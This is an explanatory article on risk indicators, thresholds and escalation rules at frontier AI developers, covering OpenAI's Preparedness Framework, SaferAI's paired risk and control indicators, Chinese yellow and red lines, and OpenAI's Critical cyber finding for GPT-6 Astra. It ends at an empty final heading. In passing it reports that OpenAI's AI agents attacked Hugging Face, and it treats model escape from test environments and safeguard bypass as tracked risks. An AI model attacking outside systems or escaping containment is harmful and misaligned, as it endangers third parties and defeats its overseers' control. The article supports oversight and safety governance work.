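# Key risk indicators and escalation thresholds for frontier AI developers

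## What a risk indicator, a threshold and an escalation rule are

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their executives and boards decide whether to continue training a model, let staff use it or release it to the public. They base these decisions on a few signals rather than the raw test logs. Some companies also set rules in advance about what must happen when a signal reaches a certain level. Risk managers in banks and other large firms have long used this method, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

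A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable signal that an organisation tracks as a proxy for the level of a risk. The risk itself usually cannot be measured directly. For example, nobody can count the attacks on a power grid that have not happened yet, but a company can count how many simulated attacks its newest model completes without help. If that number rises, the risk has probably risen too. A KRI can be precise and still mislead if it is poorly linked to the risk.

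A key risk indicator (KRI) differs from a key performance indicator (KPI), which measures how well an activity is going, and from a key control indicator (KCI), which measures how well a safeguard works. For a company that sells access to a model with strong coding skills, the number of paying customers is a KPI, the share of simulated break-ins that the model completes is a KRI, and the share of malicious requests that get past the company's filters is a KCI. The same fact can be both a KPI and a KRI. For example, a gap of only three days between the end of testing and a launch would please a product manager but alarm a risk manager. KRIs and KCIs also mean little on their own, since a model that completes most of the break-ins is more dangerous if the filters are weak. The non-profit SaferAI has proposed formally pairing the two.

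### Leading and lagging

A leading indicator moves before harm occurs. A lagging indicator records harm, or attempts at harm, that have already happened. Both terms appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the document in which the company sets out which dangerous abilities it tracks and what it will do about them. One of those abilities is self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI gives two alternative signs that a model has reached the most serious level. The leading one is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging one is a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, roughly four weeks, kept up for several months. Three months at that pace would bring about three generations of models before the lagging sign was complete. (OpenAI's usage is slightly loose here, because the sign trails the acceleration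 and not any harm from it.)

The table gives one example for each family of indicators that a frontier developer could watch.

| Family | Example | Kind | Leads or lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Share of simulated network break-ins a model completes unaided | KRI | Leads |
| Safeguard bypass | Share of prohibited requests that succeed when hired testers attack the safeguards | KCI | Leads |
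| Weight security (protecting the learned numbers that make up a model) | Number of accounts with permission to copy the weights | KCI | Leads |
| Containment | Connections from a sealed test environment to outside systems | KRI | Lags |
| Misuse | Accounts closed each month for attempted cyberattacks | KRI | Lags |
| Staff concerns | Safety concerns still unanswered after 30 days | KRI | Leads |
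| Launch process | Share of required safety reviews complete before release | KCI | Leads |
| Outside conditions | Months by which freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones | KRI | Leads |

The classifications in the last column are not always clear-cut. A bypass rate is a leading indicator when it comes from hired testers but a lagging one when it is computed from real attacks. A minor escape from a test environment is a lagging indicator of that escape, but a sensible company will also treat it as an early sign of a worse one.

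A lagging indicator may come too late to help with the harms that worry frontier developers most. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, lists speed and irreversibility among the features that set these risks apart, meaning that the harm may arrive without adequate warning signs. (The Forum is an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.) The possible lack of warning is an argument for leading indicators, but they are hard to validate. A bank can check its early signals against decades of losses, but an AI developer has no past catastrophes to check against, so its belief that a given test score foreshadows a given harm rests mostly on expert judgement.

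### Thresholds, limits and tolerance

An indicator becomes useful for decisions once it has an alert level and a limit. Reaching the alert level prompts attention and preparation, while reaching the limit, which is set higher, triggers a required action. Both should be based on the organisation's risk tolerance, the level of risk it has said it will not exceed, ideally stated as the probability of a specified harm per year.

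Frontier developers mostly use something looser, the capability threshold, which describes an ability that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps someone with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model requires adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Frontier Model Forum found a similar sequence across its members' frameworks, with one threshold for the dangerous ability and a further one for whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough to proceed. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure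 and considers it useful for risks that have not yet appeared, because a company can commit to building safeguards when a model reaches the threshold instead of building them all now.

When a threshold describes an ability, a developer needs a way to link it to test scores. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have crossed the capability threshold, but it makes the final decision by judging all the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators, adds that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but cannot prove its presence, and that the company has treated models as over the threshold when it could not rule the ability out. This is cautious, but OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways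 to draw an ability out. If so, a low score rules out less than it seems to, and how much it rules out depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability.

The published documents give the least detail on risk tolerance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which follows legal definitions, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Neither gives a yearly probability of such harm that OpenAI would accept. The Frontier Model Forum explains that such numbers are rare because AI risk estimates are more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, and the quantitative ones often come from asking experts, whereas nuclear engineers can often use component failure records.

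Developers also measure risk against different baselines. OpenAI judges help with biological weapons against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Other developers look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A fixed baseline may handicap a careful company when its rivals are careless. Measuring marginal risk allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each model adds too little risk to cross a line but the total keeps growing. OpenAI also has a marginal clause, under which a competitor's release can change its limits even if the model under test stays the same. If OpenAI can confirm that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, that it announces the change and that it stays more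 protective than the competitor.

### The parts of a usable indicator

An indicator needs more than a name and a unit before anyone can act on it. OpenAI's list of ways to check its safeguards includes how long it takes to patch a newly known jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) and how easily hired testers can open accounts without detection. Both would make good control indicators, but OpenAI offers them as illustrations and names no owner, reporting interval or level at which somebody must act.

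A complete entry has eight parts. The one below is invented, numbers included.

| Part | What it settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What exactly people count | Exercises, out of 50, in which the model in training breaks into a simulated company network without human help, in at least one of ten attempts |
| Data source | Where the number comes from and how to check it | Automatic logs of the test environment; a second team repeats five exercises each time |
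| Owner | Who answers for the reading and raises the alarm | Head of cyber evaluations, with a named deputy |
| Frequency | How old a reading can get | Every two weeks during training, and again before release |
| Alert level | When preparation starts | 14 of 50 |
| Limit | When a required action follows | 30 of 50 |
| Required action | What people must do | At the alert level, start building the safeguards that the limit calls for. At the limit, stop training and confine the model to the test environment until the chief executive has decided how to proceed |
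| Deadline | By when, and who must know | At the alert level, tell the safety advisers and the chief executive within 24 hours. At the limit, stop within four hours, tell the board's safety committee the same day and deliver a recommendation within three days |

The last two rows form the escalation rule, which specifies who must hear about a reading, how quickly, and what they must then decide or do. Developers disagree about how far such a rule should bind executives in advance.

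The alert level of 14 comes from arithmetic. Warning time is the time between the alert and the moment the indicator reaches the limit. Response time is what the organisation needs to notice, decide and put safeguards in place. An alert helps only if the warning time is at least as long as the response time, which gives

alert level ≤ limit − (pace of increase × response time).

Suppose the model solves two more exercises each week. The company may not notice a rise until the next test, up to two weeks later, and then needs six weeks to decide what to do and build the safeguards. The alert level must therefore be set for a delay of eight weeks, so it can be no higher than 30 − (2 × 8) = 14. If the pace doubles to four exercises a week, the same calculation gives 30 − (4 × 8) = −2, so even an alert level of zero would be too late. The company would have to test more often, respond faster or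 have the safeguards ready before training begins.

### How an alarm travels at OpenAI

OpenAI describes its chain of decisions most fully in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Some people take measurements, a group makes recommendations, an executive decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

It has become harder to say who measures risk indicators at OpenAI. The first version of the framework, from 2023, made a single Preparedness team responsible for evaluation, monitoring and forecasting, and the team reported regularly to the advisers above it. In a February 2025 update, OpenAI (2025) said that this team quantifies dangerous capabilities, while platform safety teams monitor how customers use the models and act against abuse. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of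 July 2026 and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, different people are in charge of different subjects. Each reading may well have a clear owner, but someone still has to compare the readings.

Before a release that the framework covers, OpenAI staff run the automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from across the company. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If the model is over a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards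 work and how much risk remains. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or proposes stricter conditions.

The SAG only makes recommendations. What OpenAI calls Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, decides whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which under the framework cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms, which it may renew. One can defend this design because a single identifiable person answers for the outcome, but the advisers depend for their seats on the person whose plans they may have to oppose.

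The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) provides oversight. It can observe the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The published text does not specify which indicator readings must be reported to the committee or set any deadlines. By the definition above, OpenAI has published who is involved at each step but only part of an escalation rule.

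OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The framework refers back to the same chain and adds a route for incidents. A report may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a customer, a regulator or the press, and an internal response plan then sets out how staff judge its severity and whom they notify. Any employee may report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework. The SAG has an urgent procedure for fast-moving dangers, and its chair is to coordinate with Leadership on an immediate response.

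The chain can move quickly when people want it to. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, described test results from the preceding few days on Astra, a then-unreleased model. Based on those results and expert assessments, OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. The firm finding followed on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

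The structure is still changing. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, after its own AI agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This would add a safety check during training, well before the release decision. The newest account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model passes from research to staff use and another before it goes to the public. It says determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas under the 2025 text the group reviewed every covered release. The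 softer wording could reflect a real change or just loose drafting.

Companies publish little about their internal dashboards. OpenAI gives no scores for its indicative thresholds in either framework and no severity scale for incidents. It publishes test results at launch, after the decision they informed. Outsiders are beginning to get limited access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as embedded assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI said it expected to deepen the arrangement over time. For now, most risk indicators for frontier developers are either proposals or inferences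 from public documents such as safety frameworks and incident reports.

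## SaferAI's proposal to pair risk indicators with control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, February 2025) proposes linking the two main types of indicator, risk and control, so that a model's measured level of danger determines how good its safeguards must be. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, and they borrowed heavily from aviation and nuclear power.

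A company that follows the method starts by setting a risk tolerance. It then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, with a probability for each step. It derives two numerical thresholds from the risk model, one for a key risk indicator (KRI) and one for a key control indicator (KCI). Once the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must meet its own. If the company cannot get its safeguards to that level, it must pause development until it can.

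### Why two choices settle the third

Where the severity of a harm is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues accept a risk tolerance stated as the probability of a described scenario, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the figure, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for airliners. Its limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying. They found no AI developer with an explicit tolerance of this kind.

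The risk that remains after a company has applied its safeguards depends on what the model can do and on how well the safeguards work. A risk model links these quantities, so the company can choose any two of tolerance, KRI threshold and KCI threshold, and the third follows:

- If it fixes the tolerance and the KRI threshold, it gets the weakest safeguards that are still good enough at that level of ability.
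- If it fixes the tolerance and the safeguards, it gets a ceiling on how capable the model may become.
- If it fixes the ability and the safeguards, it gets the risk it is actually running, and it cannot honestly claim a tolerance any lower than that.

Campos and colleagues think developers currently set a risk tolerance implicitly, through their choice of safeguards. They also point out that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so a developer that wants to stay within a tolerance mostly has to limit capability. This conflicts with the companies' business of raising capability, so the method needs a rule for stopping.

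The safeguards fall into three groups. Containment measures address the theft of model weights and the escape of a model from its test environment. Deployment measures address misuse by customers, and a bypass rate is an obvious indicator for them. The third group, which Campos and colleagues call assurance, consists of evidence that a model able to cause serious harm by itself will not do so. They suggested one possible indicator for assurance, the share of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse engineer, but said in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated an assurance process with strong guarantees.

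SaferAI wants companies to do most of the risk management work before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure grows as a release date approaches. Developers can use scaling laws (regularities in how performance grows with computing power) to predict which thresholds a planned model will cross. During training, they then only need to measure the indicators and look for unforeseen risks.

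### The Cybench example, with the steps filled in

Campos and colleagues illustrate the pairing with a fictional rule. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, the company must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The paper has "below $500M", which must be a slip for "above". The security levels come from the research organisation RAND and rate how hard it is to steal a model's weights.

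The paper does not show how one gets from 60% to level 3. A small risk model can fill the gap. **Every probability in it is invented.** Since the safeguard in the rule protects against theft, the harm has to run through theft, and the model has four steps, each of which assumes that the previous one has happened:

1. Somebody steals the weights within the year. The chance is 25% at security level 2, 10% at level 3 and 2% at level 4.
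2. The thief uses them to attempt a major cyberattack. The chance is 80%.
3. The attack succeeds. This depends on the model's ability, so the chance is 8% if the model scores 40% on Cybench, 20% if it scores 60% and 50% if it scores 80%.
4. The damage exceeds $500 million. The chance is 25%.

The yearly risk is the product of the four factors. For a model that scores 60% and a company with level 2 security, it is 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 1%.

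| Cybench score | Yearly risk at level 2 | Yearly risk at level 3 | Yearly risk at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4% | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

At a score of 60%, the risk at level 2 is no longer below 1%, so the company has to move to level 3, which is the pair in the fictional rule. Level 3 is then enough until the score reaches 80%. By the same table, a company that cannot get beyond level 3 has to keep its model's score below 80%, and a company that keeps an 80% model at level 2 is accepting a yearly risk of 2.5%, even if its policy sets a lower limit.

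If the experts underestimated the third step by a factor of three, attackers with a model that scores 60% would succeed 60% of the time instead of 20%, and the yearly risk at level 3 would be 1.2%. The company would be over its tolerance even though both of its indicators looked fine, and it would need level 4. It would also have needed level 3 much earlier, at a score slightly below 40%. If the experts had instead overestimated the third step by a factor of three, the risk at level 2 would have been only 0.33%, and the company would have paid for better security before it needed it.

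Because the steps multiply, an estimate of theft that is three times too low does exactly the same damage. If both estimates are three times too low, the risk at level 3 is 3.6%, nine times what the company believes. (The second step cannot be that far off in this direction, since 80% is already close to certainty.)

The rule also doesn't cover misuse by customers. A criminal who can pay for access to the model doesn't need to steal it, so security level 3 would not stop him. The company would need a second pair of indicators for customer misuse, probably with a bypass rate as the control indicator. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities, and theft and customer misuse would have to share it. If customer misuse already carried a yearly risk of 0.7%, the 0.4% from theft would push the total over the 1% tolerance, and level 3 would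 no longer be enough at a score of 60%.

### Attempts to estimate the numbers

Campos and colleagues admit in a footnote that such links between test scores and harm are still hard to establish. They suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. Researchers could ask the experts, for instance, which task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large listed company by ten percentage points. Dividing an attack into small steps helps because some steps matter much more than others. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of moving through a large codebase after a break-in. If attackers without AI rarely manage this, testers should watch closely for a model that can.

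SaferAI has since tried the method on real cyber risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that SaferAI chose this field because AI is already raising the risk there and cyber risk is well suited to quantification. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models for different types of attack. Each combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack into an expected yearly loss. The researchers first estimated each risk with little or no use of AI, then estimated how it would change for given scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, they ran simulations that drew repeatedly from the experts' ranges, which gives a spread of possible losses instead of the single figure in the table above.

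Nine security experts went through two rounds of estimates for one of the nine models. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This is a problem because a company would use the harder tasks to set a threshold for serious danger. To make the process easier to scale, Murray and colleagues also had language models act as experts. The language models gave lower estimates of total risk than the humans did, with narrower ranges, and the gap widened as the tasks became harder. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but a company that replaced its experts with language models would probably get lower risk estimates.

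In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected loss. But Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and present them as a way for experts to see where they disagree.

The field had not settled on a method for modeling AI risk by September 2026. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to use it. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so the criticism comes partly from insiders. Jackson and colleagues explain that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can list most of the ways a system might fail and put bounds on them, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI model operating in open-ended surroundings.

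### Should an estimate decide?

There is reason to doubt whether numbers this weak should ever be used to stop a project. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), published before SaferAI's framework, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Their "risk threshold" is what Campos and colleagues call a risk tolerance. They say risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

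SaferAI argues that a company that sets its risk tolerance in advance will find it harder to declare a risk acceptable in hindsight. Stating the tolerance in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets the company compare dangers as different as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and spend its safety budget accordingly.

Their main objection is that the estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about the attackers. Choosing a tolerance is no easier. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The period also matters, because a tolerance for harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that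 takes several years to develop.

They also worry that a company will produce low estimates if a lot depends on them. In the invented risk model, writing 15% instead of 20% for the third step would be enough to lower the risk at level 2 to 0.75% and save the company the move to level 3, and no outsider could prove the estimate wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, so that none of them controls the result, and bringing in people from outside the company.

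In their scheme, a company that exceeds its tolerance might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto, or run further in-depth tests. The company could also keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggest is too lax if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability brings large benefits. Campos and colleagues allow no such exceptions once a required control is missing.

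The two positions are closer than they look, because the hold in SaferAI's framework depends on readings that staff can take, such as a test score and a security level. The company uses the uncertain risk estimate earlier, to set the thresholds. It could treat that estimate as one consideration among several and still bind itself to the thresholds it sets. It could also add a margin for error. In the invented case, if the company required the risk to stay below 1% even if its estimate for the least certain step were tripled, it would demand security level 4 at a score of 60%. This costs more and may delay a harmless model, but I expect it to be harder to abuse than a general permission to distrust the numbers.

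### How twelve companies scored

Companies had written very little of this down by the end of 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks for SaferAI. They turned Campos and colleagues' scheme into 65 weighted criteria and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest score at 8%. A company that adopted the best-scoring text for every criterion would reach 54%.

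| Area | Median | Score with the best of all peers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Tolerances and paired thresholds belong to risk analysis and evaluation, the area where companies can copy the least from each other. No company stated a tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, or described how it had arrived at a tolerance. xAI gave a severity (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack) but no probability.

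The indicators were mostly verbal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each got 50% for describing capability thresholds in words, but eight of the twelve companies got 10% or less for numerical thresholds. Companies often used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help counts as meaningful. No company got more than 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum bypass rate of 1%. Google DeepMind did better on theft, with 50%, because it tied its capability thresholds to the RAND security levels. It also scored highest for explaining why its safeguards match its thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues found no company that showed in advance that its pairs of risk and control indicators would keep risk below a tolerance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top score, 50%, for committing to halt development when safeguards fall short.

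SaferAI was grading companies against its own scheme, and Campos, Papadatos and Murray helped to write both papers. A company that managed its risks well by some other method would lose points, and the weights reflect the graders' view of what matters. SaferAI had also contributed to the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third with 24%, as the paper discloses. Rankings differ between graders. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues did publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of their scores, so anyone can check them.

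The scores also measure written commitments, not practice, so a company with excellent internal dashboards and a vague public document would score badly. A company can also score well and break its commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. A threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model still earns credit. Some of the graded documents are now out of date, including Anthropic's, which was replaced in February 2026. The overall percentages therefore deserve less weight than the finding that no company had published a maximum bypass rate, which does not depend on how the scores are weighted.

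### Yellow and red lines

Chinese researchers have developed their own two-level scheme. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" as an early warning that a model is approaching a "red line" of extreme risk. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, built these lines into a framework for developers. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a model near a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work proceeds, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on development or release. The two lines resemble an alert level and a limit, although the yellow line already requires safeguards, not just preparation.

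In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory also reported that none of the models it tested had crossed a red line, or the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. These results are from July 2025 and quickly became outdated. Fourteen months later, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on its own scale.

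*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a newer version written for Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It attaches a release decision to each zone. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, it should release the model in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or keep the model on its own servers while it evaluates further. In the red zone, it suspends the release. The paper's example of a staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which went first to selected security partners, then to a wider group, and became downloadable only after safety evaluations.

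Tse and colleagues ask developers to set thresholds by judgment rather than calculation, considering together where people will use the model, who might abuse it, what it can do and how well society could absorb the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a well-defended society but not in a fragile one. This approach covers more factors than SaferAI's paired indicators, but it is harder for an outsider to check.

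Tse and colleagues' main conclusion, that open-weight models need lower capability thresholds, also follows from SaferAI's arithmetic. Publishing the weights raises the chance that an attacker obtains them, the first step in the invented risk model, to 100%. Even if only one attacker ever tried, the chance of a successful attack would then have to stay under 5% to keep the yearly risk below 1%, which means a Cybench score below 40%. The developer has few safeguards left to offset this. Safety training stays with the model, but Tse and colleagues report that attackers can often undo it with a few steps of further training. They therefore want developers to test both the version they intend to publish and what a skilled attacker could get out of the model after tampering with it.

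Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer because nobody can restore an ability the model never learned, but an attacker can still supply the missing information while using the model. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot withdraw it, so everyone else has to respond.

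## Capability evaluations: GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI's assessments of its models' hacking ability show how test scores become a risk decision. In less than nine months, OpenAI went from planning for a model that might reach High to declaring one Critical. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on 5 February 2026, said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and declared Astra Critical on 1 September.

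OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sorts cyber ability into three tiers. Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the definitions of High and Critical in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out what the company must do at each level. In the table, an exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break in, and a hardened system is one that its makers have strengthened against attack.

| Tier | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
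|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with attacks that use known methods | Nothing extra, since the model is below High |
| 2 (High) | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Secure the model during development, guard against misuse before release, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
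| 3 (Critical) | Find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

Nobody can directly test whether a model could break into "many" critical systems, so OpenAI relies on smaller tests with indicative thresholds.

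### February: the first model treated as High

*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI still placed that model below High but expected the rapid gains to continue. In December it announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so eight weeks later.

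In the system card for that model (the safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI explained how it had chosen its tests. It had analysed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each demanded the same three skills. It picked one benchmark for each skill:

- Professional capture-the-flag challenges test whether a model can find and exploit flaws. A challenge counts as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex.
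- CVE-Bench tests consistency on real flaws in web applications, so OpenAI measures how often a single attempt works. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%.
- Cyber Range tests complete attacks on a simulated network. A scenario counts as passed if one of 16 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight.

OpenAI called strong results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. If severe attacks need all three skills, failing one test can rule out High, but passing all three does not prove it. The Cyber Range, for example, has less clutter than a real network and no defenders who might notice and interrupt the intrusion. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI treated it as High because it could no longer rule out the possibility. Fortune (2026) quoted a less careful post by OpenAI's chief executive,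 Sam Altman, that the model "hits 'high'", beside the company's statement that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

This method is weakest at ruling out a capability, because test results give only a lower bound on ability. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High because it lacked the necessary operational consistency, and CVE-Bench is the test for consistency. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, for a total of 102 runs. If the pass mark lay between 87% and 90%, about three runs separated a model below the threshold from one above it.

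The jump on the Cyber Range makes the decision look sounder, but outside results were mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than the older GPT-5.2 Thinking in any of three categories. On simulated network attacks it succeeded 86% of the time, against 100% for the older model. (Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software, which may explain part of the gap.)

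OpenAI responded with safety training, automated monitoring, vetted access to the most advanced abilities, and enforcement that drew on threat intelligence. The Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership had reviewed the earlier models' results and judged those models below High.

### Why one failed test counts in cyber but not in biology

The rule that a model must pass every test does not apply in all of OpenAI's categories. In biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for High, each with an indicative threshold. Astra exceeded three of these thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

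| Biology test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The difference exists because the three cyber tests cover different skills that an attacker needs together, while the biology tests are closer to four measurements of a single bottleneck, practical laboratory know-how. One missing cyber skill should therefore be enough to clear the model, but one low biology score need not outweigh three high ones.

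Three of the biology thresholds are based on the score that a human expert at the 80th percentile would get, and the fourth, 80% for hands-on knowledge, was set by expert consensus. The last column corrects for refusals, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions and a refusal can be mistaken for not knowing the answer. Without the correction, Astra would have been above only two of the four thresholds. The correction deliberately errs toward a higher score, since Astra would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong.

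### August: Critical not ruled out

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It cited internal tests and expert assessments but gave no scores. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and encryption of the model weights. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools. OpenAI also planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations.

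Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. It had separately paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. The post also sets out an unusually complete escalation rule. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used for the monitored work.

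OpenAI's response was milder than a literal reading of its own rules suggests. Under that reading, a model that might be Critical may count as Critical, and development must then halt. In August, OpenAI halted part of the work and let the rest continue under the new controls. One can argue that work meeting those controls no longer fell under the halt. But the 2025 framework did not set a Critical standard and only required development to stop until one existed, so OpenAI had to write its requirements when it already had the model.

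### September: Critical declared

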